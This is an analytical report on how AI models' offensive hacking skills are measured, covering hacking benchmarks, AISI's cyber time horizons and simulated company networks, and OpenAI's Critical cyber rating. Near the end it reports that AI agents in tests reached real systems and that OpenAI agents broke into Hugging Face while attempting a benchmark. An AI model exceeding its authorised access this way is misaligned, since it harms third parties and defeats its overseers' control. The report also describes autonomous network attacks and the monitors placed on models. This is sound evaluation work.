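Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested, solving 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5%). No model solved a challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker ones succeeded. METR's success curves fall much more gradually. The test conditions may explain part of this sharp limit. Each agent could take only 15 actions and saw only its last three steps, so it had little chance of finishing a long challenge even if it had the skill.

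The researchers also broke each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the mistake. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly but solved only 10% of the challenges without them. In at least one case, the questions helped GPT-4o get past a point where it had been stuck and solve a challenge that had taken the first team 52 minutes.

First-solve times are easy to collect, but they don't measure the same thing as METR's human times. They come from the fastest of many teams, so they probably understate how long a typical expert would need. But they can also overstate the time spent on a challenge, because a team may be working on several at once and the clock runs even when nobody is working. The understatement probably matters more for short challenges, and the overstatement for very long ones.

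### What happened to the scores

Cybench scores stayed below 25% for most models through late 2024. They then rose to 82% by November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, took many of these scores from developers' own reports, some of which covered only part of the benchmark. By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that the firm's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, 2026).

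Some of the improvement could come from leaked answers, because players often publish their solutions after a competition. Zhang and colleagues cite a result from another benchmark, in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended.

Irregular therefore keeps a separate set of challenges private. The leading models scored near zero on the hardest of these until mid-2025, and about 60% by late autumn. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain that rise, but the models themselves don't account for all of it, because Irregular also changed its scaffolds during the period.

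### Real flaws in real software

Newer benchmarks use flaws that people have found in widely used software. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. An agent receives a description of a flaw and must write an input that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, which is meant to show that the agent used the right flaw. CyberGym, too, is nearly saturated. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reports that an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. The highest possible score is probably no more than 95%, because Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague.

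ExploitBench and ExploitGym set a harder goal. The agent again starts from a description, but has to turn the flaw into a working attack, ideally one that lets it run any code it likes. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, all from one web browser component, and gives partial credit for 16 levels of control. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only for full success. SRE-Bench tests a different skill, working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports these scores for its models, which it tested without the safeguards of the released products:

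| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% |

OpenAI built the second version of ExploitBench because the models might have seen the older flaws in training. GPT-6 Astra's fall from 100% to 39% is consistent with that, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, since the original benchmark includes only flaws that are known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run any code. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores are even less comparable, because the older test gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the newer one by how often a model achieved full control. The new version does show a large difference between the two models on flaws that neither is likely to have seen.

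ExploitGym's scores look low partly because many of the software flaws it includes can't be fully exploited. Its developers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% probably can be. If 65% can be, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 65% of those flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 47%.

On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose only from 55.9% on one attempt to 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have raised it to about 96%. As with the tasks in METR's suite, rerunning the agent fixed some failures, but many tasks were too hard for it. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, so this benchmark is also close to saturation.

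### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI converts its results into time horizons, as METR does, to track progress across models. AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* reports that the suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from challenges for technical people without security training to challenges for experts.

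According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's 80% horizon, giving the models a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, a figure that applies only to tasks like those in the suite.

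In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and 80% levels. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

The estimates come from only a handful of leading models, and the November one used even fewer, so a few new results could change it a great deal. The difference between the estimates therefore doesn't show that progress nearly doubled in speed over those three months. When AISI left out one model at a time to test how much the February figure depended on individual models, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model produced the trend, but it doesn't show how the choice of tasks affected it, since the tasks were the same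 for every model.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI considers it unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend, and two models from the same few weeks are too little evidence to tell.

Early reports disagreed about whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was stronger. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges in April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) then reported that GPT-5.5 had done better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. But some of the early tests used a checkpoint of Mythos Preview saved earlier in its training. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which did considerably better. Epoch AI adds that several of the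 benchmarks in the early comparisons were so close to saturation that they could hardly have shown a difference between the models.

### Why AISI keeps the token cap

The cap of 2.5 million tokens is low compared with the up to 100 million AISI allows for attacks on its simulated networks, where it finds that performance would probably keep improving with more. AISI keeps the low cap on the narrow suite partly to make models from different years comparable, and partly because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

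As with METR's suite, estimating a horizon requires tasks on which the agent fails fairly often. If an agent completes nearly everything, the slope *b* of a curve like METR's is close to zero. Since the formula divides by *b*, a small change in the results can then move the estimated horizon from days to years. The data would fit any horizon longer than the longest task, which in this suite takes a person 12 hours.

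With the token cap, models fail some tasks again, but the horizon now measures token efficiency as well as skill, because a model that needs fewer tokens for the same attack gets a longer horizon. Efficiency does matter to an attacker who pays for tokens. The cap probably also makes progress look slower, because recent models gain the most from a larger budget.

Even with the cap, the newest models complete nearly all of the suite's longest tasks. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt within that cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

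Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate. An agent that could do 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks would have a 26% chance of being able to do all six in a random selection, and one that could do only 61% would still have a 5% chance. A single task can also decide whether an agent reaches the 80% level, because five successes out of six make 83% and four make 67%. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore support the claim that their horizons are long, probably at least several hours, but they don't support a more precise figure.

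### Horizons from other researchers

A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, combined seven public benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, with new tasks or timings to make a set of 291 tasks (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Ten professional hackers helped calibrate the human times. The study tested models ranging from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The last two had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, respectively.

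| Tasks and period | Success level | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Narrow cyber suite, November 2025 estimate | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Narrow cyber suite, February 2026 estimate | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

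AISI calculated the last row from METR's results, leaving out Mythos Preview. The recent doubling times are all between about four and six months, although the researchers used different tasks, human times and success levels. Many of the models are the same, so the agreement mainly suggests that the trend doesn't depend on one set of tasks.

The horizons themselves are harder to compare. In METR's data, an 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon. At that ratio, the 50% horizon of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 38 minutes. That is plausible given AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, but the ratio may well differ for hacking.

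The choice of method can greatly change the measured time horizon. An earlier study, Peters (2025), *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks. It found a doubling time of about 5 months, but a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models. Going from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, or more than two years at Lyptus Research's rate, but the models are only about eight months apart. Most of the difference must therefore come from the method, unless progress was far faster than either study found.

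Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, lists some likely causes. The first study ran each model only once per task, relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates of human times, and took all its longer tasks from competitions. Peters had anchored many estimates to first-solve times, and agreed with a commenter that this could be an important reason the horizons were so much shorter than METR's. Planned improvements included running each model several times per task, getting estimates from a professional, and adding CyberGym and another benchmark based on real vulnerabilities.

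Token budgets affect the measured horizon just as much. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain that large would normally take about ten months. A cyber horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget.

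Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index that doesn't use human times. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). This supports AISI's finding that both models were above trend, but the evidence isn't fully independent because the index includes AISI's own challenges and simulated networks.

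Lyptus Research also tested GLM-5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Clark reports that it was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI later estimated a similar lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months. If those lags hold, a hacking skill that one company can restrict today will be available without restrictions within about half a year.

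### What an isolated challenge leaves out

A capture-the-flag player knows that the system has a weakness and that exploiting it will reveal the flag, but an intruder on a company's network knows neither. Most machines there may have nothing useful on them, and a weakness in one may only lead to another machine that needs a different attack. Zhang and colleagues note that a challenge usually tests one skill, while real attacks can require exploiting several weaknesses in sequence.

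Irregular found in late 2025 that models often chose sensible individual commands but were poor at strategy. They had trouble keeping track of what they had learned about a network, changing course when one route was blocked, and keeping to a plan over thousands of actions. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so the suite can't test planning over several days.

Newer models' improvement on long tasks may not show up in isolated challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on both isolated challenges and longer scenarios. The differences on the isolated challenges were small because both models already did well on many of them. On the longer scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%.

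Isolated challenges can also make a weaker model look closer to the best ones than it is. Open-weight models were further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on its narrow tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long attack.

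Most challenges have no defenders either. A player can try hundreds of things unnoticed, but the same activity on a real network might lead the owner to shut the intruder out. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone leave this out. A longer cyber horizon therefore means that agents can carry out harder attacks on a fixed target, but real targets may also be getting harder to attack.

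## Attacks on simulated company networks

An intruder who gets into one machine on a company's network must work out what else is there, obtain passwords or other credentials, and move between machines until they reach one that holds the data or gives control of the rest. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can watch an agent attempt the whole sequence without endangering a real company. AISI has built several and tested enough successive models on them to show how quickly the results have changed.

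### How a cyber range works

The machines in a range are virtual (software imitates a complete computer), so a few physical servers can hold a small company's network. The builders install ordinary services, create user accounts and decide which machines can connect to which. In AISI's first two ranges, they also planted a chain of weaknesses leading from the agent's starting point to its goal.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections with limited connections between them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without credentials. It has to find weaknesses, collect credentials, move through the network and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and marks the main stages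 as milestones.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The agent has to get through ordinary office computers to reach it.

On both ranges, the agent receives a goal, a way to issue commands and a token budget. In AISI's description of the scenario, the attacker has already gained access to the network. Nobody monitors the simulated network, and the agent can keep trying new approaches until it reaches the goal or runs out of tokens.

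AISI reports the average number of steps an agent completes over several runs and how many runs reached the end. Counting steps this way requires the builders to know them in advance, which they do when they have planted the route themselves. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* instead uses attack trees for attacks that can branch. These diagrams record what an attacker must have achieved before each step becomes possible. Irregular built the test because models that do well on separate tasks often fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches, or fix errors that their own actions caused.

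The steps of The Last Ones vary in length, so the share of steps a model completes can overstate how much of the work it has done. AISI's paper of March 2026, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack. The best run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%). An expert would have needed about 16 minutes on average for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

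The 14 hours are an estimate, and in April AISI estimated 20 hours for the same 32 steps. Both estimates are longer than the longest task in AISI's suite of isolated challenges. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from its ranges because it still had only two in May.

### Eighteen months of partial progress

The March paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed an average of 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before it at the same budget.

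No model finished the range in this period, but the average number of steps completed rose almost sixfold. This doesn't mean that ability grew sixfold, because the early steps are shorter and GPT-4o hardly got past them.

Models made much less progress on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three. The paper still describes this as a change, because these were the first models to complete any steps reliably.

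The table adds later results for The Last Ones at a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first checkpoint tested) | 100 million | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 22 |

The averages come from few runs, especially at the larger budget. AISI ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ten times each with up to 100 million tokens, but it ran several older models only five times with that budget and did not run GPT-4o with it at all. With five runs, one lucky or unlucky run can move the average by several steps.

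### What a larger token budget adds

The March paper found that performance rose log-linearly with the budget. Each multiplication of the budget by the same factor added about the same number of steps:

average steps = *a* + *b* log10(tokens)

Here *b* is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase in the token budget. For Opus 4.6, *b* is about 6 based on the table, so each doubling of the budget added just under two steps. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens gave the same gain as going from 50 to 100 million. The gain per token shrinks steadily, but the researchers saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. The largest gain they measured from a tenfold increase was 59%, which fits the rise from 9.8 steps to about 16.

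This may be partly because the later steps are longer. The tokens an agent needs grow much faster than the time a human needs, so an agent would then need far more tokens for each new step in the second half of the range.

The researchers point out that the gains from a bigger budget require no particular technical sophistication. The person running the agent only has to raise a limit and pay the bill, so a test with a small budget can understate what an unskilled attacker with some money could achieve.

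However, a larger token budget alone would not have taken Opus 4.6 to the end. If the trend had continued, reaching an average of 32 steps would have required nearly 400 times as many tokens, or almost 40 billion per run. The trend might not have continued, because more tokens don't help an agent that has run out of workable ideas.

The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the model. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, completed about six more steps at 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 had gained about as many from a tenfold increase in tokens.

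### The first complete attacks

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that it did so in three of ten runs. The model completed 22 steps on average, matching the best single run by any model in the March 2026 paper.

Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that the model completed. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, just over half of the 32 on the list. Performance was still rising when the runs reached 100 million tokens.

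GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. AISI first reported that the model had finished the range in two of ten runs, then in May reported three of ten. By then, AISI had also received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

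Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to establish small differences. If the two checkpoints were equally good and chance alone had distributed their nine successes on The Last Ones among the 20 runs, the newer one would still have had six or more about 18% of the time. The stronger evidence that it was better is that it finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and had better results in AISI's isolated challenges. AISI concludes that further work on the same model can produce a large gain without a new release.

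Under the product rule, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% is enough to increase the share of complete runs on a 32-step attack from 30% to 60%. This is only a rough guide, because the steps on a range are not equally hard or independent, and agents can retry them.

The 7-step attack in Cooling Tower remained unsolved for longer than the 32-step attack, so the number of steps was a bad guide to difficulty. The earlier Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 both got stuck among the ordinary office computers before they reached the industrial equipment. AISI notes that their failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean they are poor at attacking such equipment.

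In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and an agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI expected ranges without defences to stop being hard enough to tell the best models apart. It planned to build hardened networks, and others with active monitoring and people or software responding to attacks as they happened.

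### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of its new ranges. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way through a company network when nobody has intentionally left one.

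The builders of The Last Ones included a solution and checked that it worked. On Zero Energy, AISI's staff tried to close every route they could think of and did not know whether any remained, so a model that succeeds there has found something the designers missed.

The network follows many standard defensive practices. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the company's computers are divided into three separately administered groups, for general business, network management, and research. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the computers detects malicious activity and can respond automatically.

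The agent started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login to it. It had to gain administrative control over the research group's Windows computers and prove this by obtaining one particular credential, much like the flag in a hacking challenge. AISI gave the agent only this objective. The agent also had no internet access, so it couldn't look anything up or download tools.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release.

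| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable | not applicable |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model.

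The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Many headlines used this figure, but the typical run took almost three times as long and cost $168. That is still little money for such an attack. At the rates METR paid the people it timed, it would buy two to three hours of a skilled person's work.

The result also did not depend on an unusually large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

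Some news reports compare the five hours with the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to this comparison, because the time spent making the test doesn't show how long a team of human attackers would need to pass it.

### How the models got through

AISI was struck by both how often the two Astra models succeeded and how they worked. When known methods failed against a service, the models formed hypotheses about how it behaved and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they learned on different machines, and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models found attack paths that AISI had not deliberately included. AISI describes the work as original security research, and had not seen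 a model do anything like it on its earlier ranges.

The earlier ranges gave models little reason to invent their own route, because there was a planted one to follow. The new behaviour could therefore come partly from the new kind of target. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same target and never got through, which suggests that the newer models' ability also matters.

Two models worked on one network for 15 or 40 hours and reached the goal every time. They have evidently overcome much of the weakness at strategy that Irregular found in late 2025, at least on a small network.

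An all-or-nothing score exaggerates jumps like this one, from no successes to success on every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol may have completed part of the task before failing, and AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. In Irregular's longer scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra performed much more similarly. The gap between them on Zero Energy is real, but specific to a task whose difficulty happened to fall between their abilities.

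Perfect scores are also less precise than they look. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 of its runs, and a model with a rate of 76% would have about the same chance of succeeding in 11 out of 11. The results therefore show that both Astra models succeed on this network most of the time, but not which is more reliable. In the table, the two models now differ only in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra was more than two and a half times as efficient on both.

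Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, was saturated on its first use. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected it to last a lot longer. Results on The Last Ones had also improved quickly, from a best run of 22 steps in the March paper to complete runs in a majority of attempts in May. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from the two results.

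### The unintended head start

AISI misconfigured the network's router, which made Zero Energy easier than planned. The agents were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network and break into an externally facing machine before going further. Instead, they could reach protected internal services from their starting machine. They still had no login, but in effect they started with a foothold inside.

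The test therefore shows that both models could turn a weak position inside a well-designed network into control of its most sensitive part, but not that either could have broken in from outside.

The result is still useful. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also assumed that the attacker had gained access, so Zero Energy as AISI ran it is comparable with them in this respect. Real attackers may also find the first stage already done. RAND observed one model using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND concludes that agents could exploit systems whose owners had only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. Real networks also contain mistakes that their owners don't know about, so an undetected mistake in a test network is not in itself unrealistic. But AISI can't tell how much of the success was due to the mistake in Zero Energy.

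### No one watching

The more important difference from real companies is that Zero Energy had no security team. Its protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, shut down an account or disconnected a machine. AISI therefore can't say whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access once someone noticed them, or done lasting damage.

Median running times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours would give an alert security team time to react. The models' experiments may also be conspicuous, because an attacker testing hypotheses about a system will often be wrong. But the fastest run took little more than five hours, and many organisations have nobody watching at night.

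Irregular's results make the absence of defenders look more serious, because ranges without defenders test skills at which the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is strong, but largely leave out its weaker skill of evasion, or staying undetected. In Irregular's isolated challenges, Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

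Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the model succeeded in all 11 attempts on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Irregular's targets may have been better protected. Zero Energy had the router mistake, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well on the kind of virtual machines the range uses. The computers also lacked the security updates released since September 2026. Until someone tests the same model on both sets of targets with the same budget, the results suggest only that GPT-6 Astra can successfully attack a carefully designed network with a few gaps, but not one with hardly any.

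Zero Energy also differs from most companies in ways whose overall effect is hard to judge. It is small, and all of its computers are on its own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. It has no forgotten old systems and no real employees, who could be tricked but might also notice something odd. A larger, messier network offers an attacker more ways in but is also harder to navigate. The agents never had to search through thousands of machines for the few that mattered.

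### What the result allows AISI to conclude

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, which are meant to make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI routinely does this to find out the most that a model can do. The public versions might refuse the same instructions, and the test doesn't measure how well their safeguards hold.

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on it, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The description is fair for the range, because two models have already demonstrated what they can do there. It doesn't apply to a company with an active security team, where the same models could do worse.

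Within those limits, AISI concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network than before without human help, and that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. In its view, the results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in its highest cyber risk category. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

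That last judgement must also rest on AISI's other tests, because Zero Energy can't show whether progress is speeding up. It has results for only three models, all from one company, and two of them have perfect scores. The range does give strong evidence that models improved between April and November. In April, the best model completed the attack on a weakly defended network with a planted route in three of ten runs. By November, a model could reliably get through a much better protected network with no planted route.

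AISI plans to test leading models from other companies on Zero Energy, which would show whether the result is particular to OpenAI's models. It will also give the next version two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold inside it. If a model succeeds only from the inside, that would show that breaking in is the harder part, which AISI could not learn this time because of the router mistake. The published results still do not include the live response to an attack that AISI had planned in April. Adding it would probably lower the scores, so that models that now all succeed could again be told apart.

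## Tests by developers and governments before a model is released

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how much protection it needs. OpenAI sets out its rules for this in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose. With each major release, OpenAI publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

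### Thresholds and pass marks

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. In each area a model can reach a High threshold and then a Critical one, the top level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

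- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real systems, and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition includes a score, so OpenAI's staff have to judge whether results on a handful of tests meet the criteria of "many" systems or a "novel" strategy.

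The tests behind that judgement change as models become too capable for them. OpenAI used to assess the High level partly with its own capture-the-flag challenges, but it has retired them because they were saturated. For the Critical level, it uses public benchmarks such as ExploitGym and SRE-Bench, two internal tests, and attacks on real software under its experts' supervision.

In biology, OpenAI sets approximate pass marks, often based on experts' scores. Whether a model passes can depend on how its refusals are scored. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about obscure laboratory know-how, below the experts' 80%, but its safety training had made it refuse or only partly answer some of them. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, to get an upper limit on what the model might know, the score rose to 90%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions.

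### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to receive that rating, and most of the argument for the rating dates from August and September.

On 7 August, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, about seven months after deploying its first model with a High cyber rating in February.

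GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence of its ability to exploit software flaws, because it may have seen the flaws used in the benchmark during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that to take control of the program. In OpenAI's newer version of the test, which has 20 recent flaws, the model also found and exploited two that the software's maintainers didn't know about.

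Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges built on software similar to the software OpenAI uses in its own systems, for example to run code or filter network traffic. Nearly all the flaws in the challenges were previously unknown. GPT-6 Astra solved ten of the 22 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

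The expert-led tests come closest to the first condition. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The model could search the web and direct up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts checked its work and watched for danger but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. The model built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

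The model's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours. The experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections, and they then had the model adapt its attack.

Results from one browser and one operating system, even with the benchmarks added, are limited evidence about "many" systems. Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A lower rating would have been defensible on the first condition alone. OpenAI argues for caution because any test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. Rating a model too low is also the worse mistake, because it leaves a dangerous model under-protected, while rating it too high causes delays and irritates customers.

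OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which were released together, its most capable models for cybersecurity tasks so far, and rates both Critical. It had already given GPT-6 Astra that rating, so it would have needed a strong reason to rate a more capable successor lower.

AISI's result on Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the second condition. According to Thesis9, AISI considers that the two Astra models, given only a high-level goal, devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. This is more direct evidence than the exploit benchmarks, which test one stage of an attack. But the misconfigured router let the models skip breaking in, so the attack wasn't quite complete from start to finish, and the network had no security team, so it was only partly hardened. I still think the second condition is better supported than the first, because the models got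 through a whole network whose designers had tried to close every route.

### What the rating requires

OpenAI can still release a model with a Critical rating, but the rating requires safeguards during development as well as after release. OpenAI must judge that these safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, both from people misusing the model and from the model taking harmful actions nobody authorised.

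Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting ExploitGym. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August, after new security requirements were in place.

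OpenAI now encrypts the saved versions of its Astra models and restricts who can use them inside the company. Automatic monitors scan the models' actions and written reasoning whenever the models use tools, and alert staff who can stop the work. A new model must pass behavioural tests before employees can use it.

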